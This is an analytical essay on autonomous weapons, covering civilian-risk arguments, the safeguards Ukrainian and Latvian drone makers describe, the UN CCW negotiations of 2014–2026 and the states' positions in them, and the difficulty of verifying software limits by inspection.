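The best argument for on-board recognition is that weapons without it can be more dangerous to civilians. An artillery shell or a mine can't identify a bus and avoid hitting it, and a jammed drone without recognition software may miss its target and explode wherever it comes down. At UN meetings, American and British delegates have argued that automatic identification can reduce the risk to civilians by improving speed and accuracy. Some developers also claim that it can be more precise than a human pilot, whose video feed may be full of static.

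Russell replies that this assumes armies would use autonomous weapons just as they now use piloted drones. If they used them more often, or in less clear-cut situations, more civilians could die even though each drone was more accurate, just as more frequent wars could cancel the gain from Arkin's robots. The comparison with artillery is also fair only if the drone replaces a shell. In Ukraine it may instead replace a piloted drone, or allow an attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

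Russell notes that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is adequate by military standards, because an army can send three. If they fail independently, at least one of the three will succeed 99.2 per cent of the time. But if they run the same software and it can't recognise a tank under snow, all three may fail.

Drones that share software can repeat the same mistake and kill civilians each time, just as every radar of the model in DARPA's story shared a weakness. If the software mistakes a milk lorry for a fuel tanker, every drone with that version may attack lorries of that model until someone notices, which could take a long time when nobody can see the drones' video. Engineers could then correct the mistake in every copy with one update.

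### The limits that makers and armies describe

Manufacturers who describe safeguards usually say that a person picks the target or gives the order to fire. The claims below come from manufacturers or the armed forces, mostly as reported by 24 Канал's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь, украинские дроны вышли на новый*. The account of ALITA, a system that Kokhanovskyy's current company is developing, comes from РБК-Украина's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор*.

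| System | What a person decides | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| TFL-1, a Ukrainian module for several types of drone | Marks the target | Follows it and finishes the attack if the link fails |
| LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone | Selects the target | Steers itself to impact |
| Blaze, a Latvian interceptor | Decides whether to fire | Detects and follows the target |
| ALITA, a planned Ukrainian air-defence battery | Gives the final order to strike | Launches interceptors and flies them towards the threat |

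These safeguards control who chooses the target. None of the statements mentions anything the drone is programmed not to hit, such as an ambulance. With TFL-1 and LITAVR, a person decides on the target before the link fails, so a bus that arrives after that decision is protected only if the pilot can still intervene.

The amount of human judgement also depends on the workload. ALITA would have 64 interceptors and a crew of two. If a raid required all the interceptors within two minutes, each person would have to give an order about every four seconds. That pace may be acceptable against Shahed attack drones, but the company also intends the system to be used against helicopters, which have people aboard.

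Ukraine's government officially prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, according to РБК-Украина. The ban can't cover all AI, because the defence ministry promotes drones that recognise equipment and steer themselves during the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). More plausibly, it prohibits software from making the final decision to attack, which would rule out "Terminator mode" but allow target lock.

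Armies also hold back for fear of hitting their own side. The expert in UNN warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Valle (2026) judged in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. This fear protects civilians who live close to an army's own soldiers much more than it protects people in an enemy city.

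Ukraine is short of soldiers, and software that chooses targets would let each operator control more drones. Kokhanovskyy says the authorities are already discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the ban.

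## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2014–2026

Ukraine's government can relax its ban on AI in the final stage of an attack because no treaty sets specific limits on drones that choose their own targets. Governments have discussed such limits in Geneva since 2014 under the CCW, the convention that also includes the mine protocols. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the discussions for two more years.

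The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support or hold up a meeting over procedure. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules for that year's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted observers. The parties had to meet informally instead.

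### From eleven principles to a set of elements

The talks began with three meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has done most of the work since.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should also assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment, but the principle on risk names no particular limit, so a state could follow it without building any into a weapon. In a 2023 report, the group called for limits on targets, duration and scope.

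That year the parties also gave the group a new task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on this over the next three years.

Supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up a separate meeting in New York. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Officials from 96 countries attended the meeting in May 2025.

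In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC put the number of supporting states at 163. Such resolutions do not bind the parties to the CCW. A government that votes for negotiations in New York can still settle for less in Geneva, where it needs the agreement of the states that voted no.

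### The last two days of the expert group

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new draft. He had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing among other things. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records his reasons. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. He suggested that the subject might return in later negotiations.

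In den Bosch also softened a duty on states to ensure understanding, requiring only that they ensure something "can be understood". The difference matters if an engineer at the factory understands how a drone picks its targets but the officer who launches it does not.

Switzerland called the new draft a minimum and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk. More deletions followed before the group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. The official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. Human Rights Watch blames several states, including Russia and the United States.

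The text also lost a requirement that only a human may change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. In a statement on the last draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep it. Norway and France said it was missing at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

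The adopted report still contains a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which negotiators had never agreed on in earlier rounds. It says states need "control and human judgment" to comply with the law, and includes measures on risk and accountability. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result".

The order of the words "control and human judgment" was a compromise. Greece preferred "human judgment and control", according to a United Nations transcript of the debate, and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Because "human" comes after "control", a government could argue that software may exercise the control, for example by keeping a drone inside a boundary. Greece accepted the new order because, as it read the draft, the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy summarized the adopted version as saying that they do so "directly or indirectly".

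### Duties on the weapon and duties on its users

The drafts contained the fullest list of built-in constraints that the CCW talks had produced. The table begins with the limits and stopping mechanisms in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS. It shows whom or what each provision would bind and whether it was kept.

| Provision in the drafts | What it binds | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Either the weapon, through a stored list, or its use, through the choice of area | Unclear |
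| Duration | Either, but only the weapon once it is out of contact | Unclear |
| Area | Either, with the same exception | Unclear |
| Number of attacks | Either a counter in the software or a crew that loads only a few rounds | Unclear |
| Self-destruction, self-neutralisation or self-deactivation | The weapon | Unclear |
| Ability to intervene | Both, because the weapon needs a receiver and somebody has to be watching | Unclear |
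| Only a human may change targets or mission parameters | Both, because the software must refuse to change them itself and a person must authorise changes | Out |
| Reliability and predictability | The weapon | Out |
| Traceability | Both, because the weapon must keep records and people must preserve them | Out |
| New legal review after a modification | People | Out |
| Reduction of bias | Mostly the developers | In |
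| Anticipated effects that can be understood | Both | In |

The unclear entries matter most for built-in constraints. Norway said that the adopted report lists only "some measures" for keeping human control, and no delegation at the preparatory meeting said whether these included the limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks. The ICRC complained that the report restates general rules without turning them into specific guidance for those who develop and use the weapons. This criticism suggests that any limits left in the report are brief or vague. The 2023 report's limits on targets, duration and scope remain on record either way.

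Even if all four limits survived, the deletion of "design" makes it easier for a state to argue that orders to its officers are enough. But some limits on use depend on how the weapon is built. A commander may order a loitering munition to search for no more than two hours, but if nobody can contact it after launch, only a built-in timer or an empty fuel tank will end the search. Planners can limit target types without changing the weapon, by sending it to a stretch of sea where they expect to find only warships.

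The deletion affects manufacturers. Hague Convention VIII forbade navies to lay certain mines unless they were "so constructed" as to become harmless, so navies had little reason to buy such mines without the mechanism. If a rule doesn't cover construction, a company can still find lawful buyers for a drone that has no timer. The buyer is then responsible for not sending it where a timer is needed, and may have no drones with timers to send instead.

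"Reliability" and "predictability" were probably the most useful words removed from the text. A limit on area is of little use if the drone cannot reliably determine its position. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to work as anticipated against an adaptive enemy, so the United States already asks its engineers for much of what was removed. If it wanted these words out, it was probably objecting to an international standard rather than to the idea.

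### What the Red Cross and the campaigners want

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, because the person who activates one cannot judge in advance whether its attacks will be lawful. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". In a working paper presented for the final expert session, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars.

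It is fairly clear how these rules would have applied to weapons in recent wars. Harpy could still have attacked air-defence radars if its patrol was short and confined enough to be predictable. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have been unlawful whatever its software recognised, because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature. The Ukrainian quadcopters in "Terminator mode" would have been banned if they searched for soldiers.

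The restriction would keep armies from using autonomous weapons against some lawful targets. A piloted drone could attack a civilian lorry carrying shells, which is a lawful target because of its use, but an autonomous drone could not. An army whose radio links were jammed would have to let the lorry through or find another weapon. The word "directly" also leaves the same gap as Canning's rule about attacking equipment, since a weapon that targets a tank may kill its crew.

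Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, asks for a treaty similar to the ICRC's. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the coalition joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking the CCW parties for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They wanted rules in place before armies depended on these weapons, and thought talks without a deadline would keep stalling while states deployed them.

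The UN human rights office added a concern about weapons outside state control. It warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless governments prohibit them. A treaty would not bind a criminal gang, but it could reduce the number of such weapons that companies make and governments lose track of. (Armenia had wanted the expert group's text to address transfers and diversion, but the draft of 3 September left them out.)

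### The American, Russian and Israeli positions

The United States argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. In 2025 it objected to a background paper that treated "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as a settled concept. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the American delegation said that the phrase was new, that the law did not require it and that states understood it in different ways. It wanted the group to set out existing legal duties in detail, along with measures for carrying them out.

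That argument has some force, because a treaty built on a phrase that governments interpret differently could hide their disagreement instead of settling it. But existing law also requires a commander to take feasible precautions without saying how long a drone may search by itself before the commander's assessment is out of date. The ICRC and the Pentagon can therefore agree on every existing rule and still disagree about whether a drone may search for two hours.

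Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says that the United States and Russia both favour national guidelines over binding international rules. The United States also sought flexibility in the September text, particularly on human judgement. At the preparatory meeting, its delegation asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. It said an instrument would need more detailed work than before, though a long mandate also suits a government that is in no hurry to agree on an instrument.

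Russia was blunter in its own statement to the preparatory meeting, saying that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could significantly reduce the harm from their use. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said that states should decide for themselves what forms and methods of control to use. Under that approach, a government could say that it exercised control over the Zaporizhzhia drone because an officer had chosen the petrol station.

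Israel said much less. Its delegate praised the September report as proof that the CCW was the right forum, stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of its recommendations, and offered to continue the discussion under future mandates. The delegate did not argue against a treaty, but Israel later opposed the proposal for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

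Some other states with weapons industries were also wary. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, said on 4 September that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted the group to have enough time to deliberate. China supported the development of rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept.

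Singapore made a more careful case for waiting. It shared the hope for binding rules, but argued that a treaty without the states that build and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. Norway answered that negotiations are the place to resolve the remaining differences, and that ten years of discussion had produced enough to start from. Human Rights Watch argued that a few military powers had repeatedly exploited the consensus rule to block talks. If that is right, waiting for those powers to agree gives them a reason to keep blocking.

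The Ottawa treaty on mines is evidence for both sides. Campaigners and willing governments negotiated it outside the CCW, and its members destroyed tens of millions of mines. But Russia never joined, and five of Russia's neighbours have now left. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might well change what its members buy but have little direct effect on Russian drones in Ukraine.

### The Seventh Review Conference

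By early September, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of all parties, up from the 66 that Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted in August. Panama mentioned Article 8 of the convention as another possible route, since it allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. Seventy would be enough, but the conference would probably also decide by consensus.

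An ICRC representative stressed to the preparatory meeting that the expert group's old mandate was over. The ICRC was afraid that the parties would simply renew it. Brazil and Ireland said they would not accept a simple renewal, and Panama proposed that, if one happened, the group should meet for no more than five days a year.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

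The compromise gives the expert group two years to produce an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal status. The instrument could become a binding protocol in 2028 or a set of guidelines, but a single party could block it by refusing to agree.

Press reports differ over the verb in the mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says that some delegations rejected "negotiate" and that the parties agreed on "develop". But the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the parties had a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, and the conference president spoke of its "elaboration", according to Anews. The official English word is probably "elaborate", because RTS broadcasts in French, and *élaborer* can mean either "develop" or "elaborate".

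Reports also disagree about the name of the president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. RTS names him correctly, though its English version omits the umlaut. Anews calls him Thorneycroft, which looks like a mistake, since the automatic transcript of the September meeting has "Toney" and "Turney", which sound much more like Thöni.

The verb mattered to the delegations because "negotiate" implies that states are bargaining over a text they intend to adopt, while "elaborate" lets a government take part for two years without accepting that a treaty should follow. "Elaborate" still goes further than the previous mandate, which only let the group formulate elements that an instrument might contain. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

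Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She also conceded that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Human Rights Watch objected that the mandate did not set out the steps for adopting new rules.

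Both judgements are reasonable. A group that must produce an instrument has a clearer goal than one that collects elements, and it can restore the words it lost in September. But even with the extra two years, the governments that removed those words can still veto the new text.

### Could one state check another's software?

If the parties agreed by 2028 that every autonomous drone must stop searching after two hours, an inspection might not show whether a drone would keep to that limit. An inspector can take a mine apart and measure its battery, but a drone's limit may be just a number in its memory, which the owner can change the day after the inspection without altering the drone's appearance.

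A ban on autonomous weapons would have a similar problem, because the expert group's definition depends on what a system can do. A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked and a drone that searches for targets on its own may carry the same camera and computer, so a software update can turn one into the other. If the owner removes the search software before an inspection, the inspectors will find an ordinary piloted drone.

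In September, Türkiye ruled out letting foreign inspectors read the code, saying that nobody should interpret the report as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. States have military as well as commercial reasons for secrecy, because an inspector who learns how a drone recognises tanks can tell his own army how to disguise them. Reading the code would also not be enough, because the version inspectors read may differ from the one in the drone, and learned recognition software contains no line that defines a tank.

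Inspectors could instead check whether software has changed without reading it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different string. A check could work as follows:

1. The owner and the inspectors agree on a tested version of the software, and the inspectors keep its string. They cannot work out the software from the string.
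2. The owner installs this version in all its drones.
3. Later the inspectors pick drones at random. A protected chip in each one calculates the string for the software that is actually running.
4. If a string does not match, somebody has changed that drone's software.

Inspectors can detect altered software by checking a small random sample of drones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 drones carry altered software, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. But the checks work only if the owner cannot restore the approved version first. If loading it takes five minutes per drone, 100 technicians could restore all 10,000 in under nine hours, so the inspectors would have to arrive with almost no warning.

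The drone's owner also has the chip, and may be able to make it report the expected string whatever software the drone is running. Each side would need a chip that its rival could not have tampered with and that it could trust not to spy on it. Even friendly states would find it hard to agree on such a chip, and enemies would find it much harder.

Mission data raises another difficulty, because crews have to enter a new boundary and perhaps a new target list before each flight. If the hash covers this data, every drone fails the check after a normal briefing, but if it doesn't, a crew can enter a boundary of any size. A treaty could solve part of this problem by fixing maximum values in the protected software, such as two hours and 20 kilometres, and letting crews choose anything lower, though there is no comparable maximum for a list of targets.

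Some limits can be physical rather than written in software. A drone with fuel for two hours cannot search for three, and a munition that explodes on its first target cannot attack a second. An inspector could check both by looking at the weapon. The owner might fit a bigger fuel tank, but that takes more work than changing a number in software and leaves visible evidence. Physical limits can restrict time, distance and the number of attacks, but they cannot make a drone avoid a bus. A small tank also shortens the drone's range, and armies want long range.

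A state could store a log of each mission and give its hash to an international body, so that any later change to the log could be detected. Investigators could then demand the log after a suspicious strike. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia shows how much such evidence can reveal, but investigators could read that drone's software only because it was unencrypted. A drone that has lost its link may destroy its log when it explodes, and a government with something to hide may refuse to hand over any logs that survive. The expert group's drafts asked for traceability, which would have given states a reason to keep such records, but the adopted report does not.

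The United States and India made a more modest suggestion, that states exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons. This could help an army that wants to comply but does not know how to test its weapons for compliance. The information would be poor evidence about a rival, because a government that had removed a limit would be unlikely to disclose it.

A rule that other states cannot verify may still be worth having. The amended mine protocol has no inspectors to test timers, and relies on each party to prevent and punish violations by its own people. Similarly, an army's lawyers can inspect software that other states will never see. They need to review it again whenever engineers change it, but these repeat legal reviews were among the measures missing from the September report. The United States, which opposed a binding instrument in November, has said it wants the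 group to work more on when and how to carry them out.
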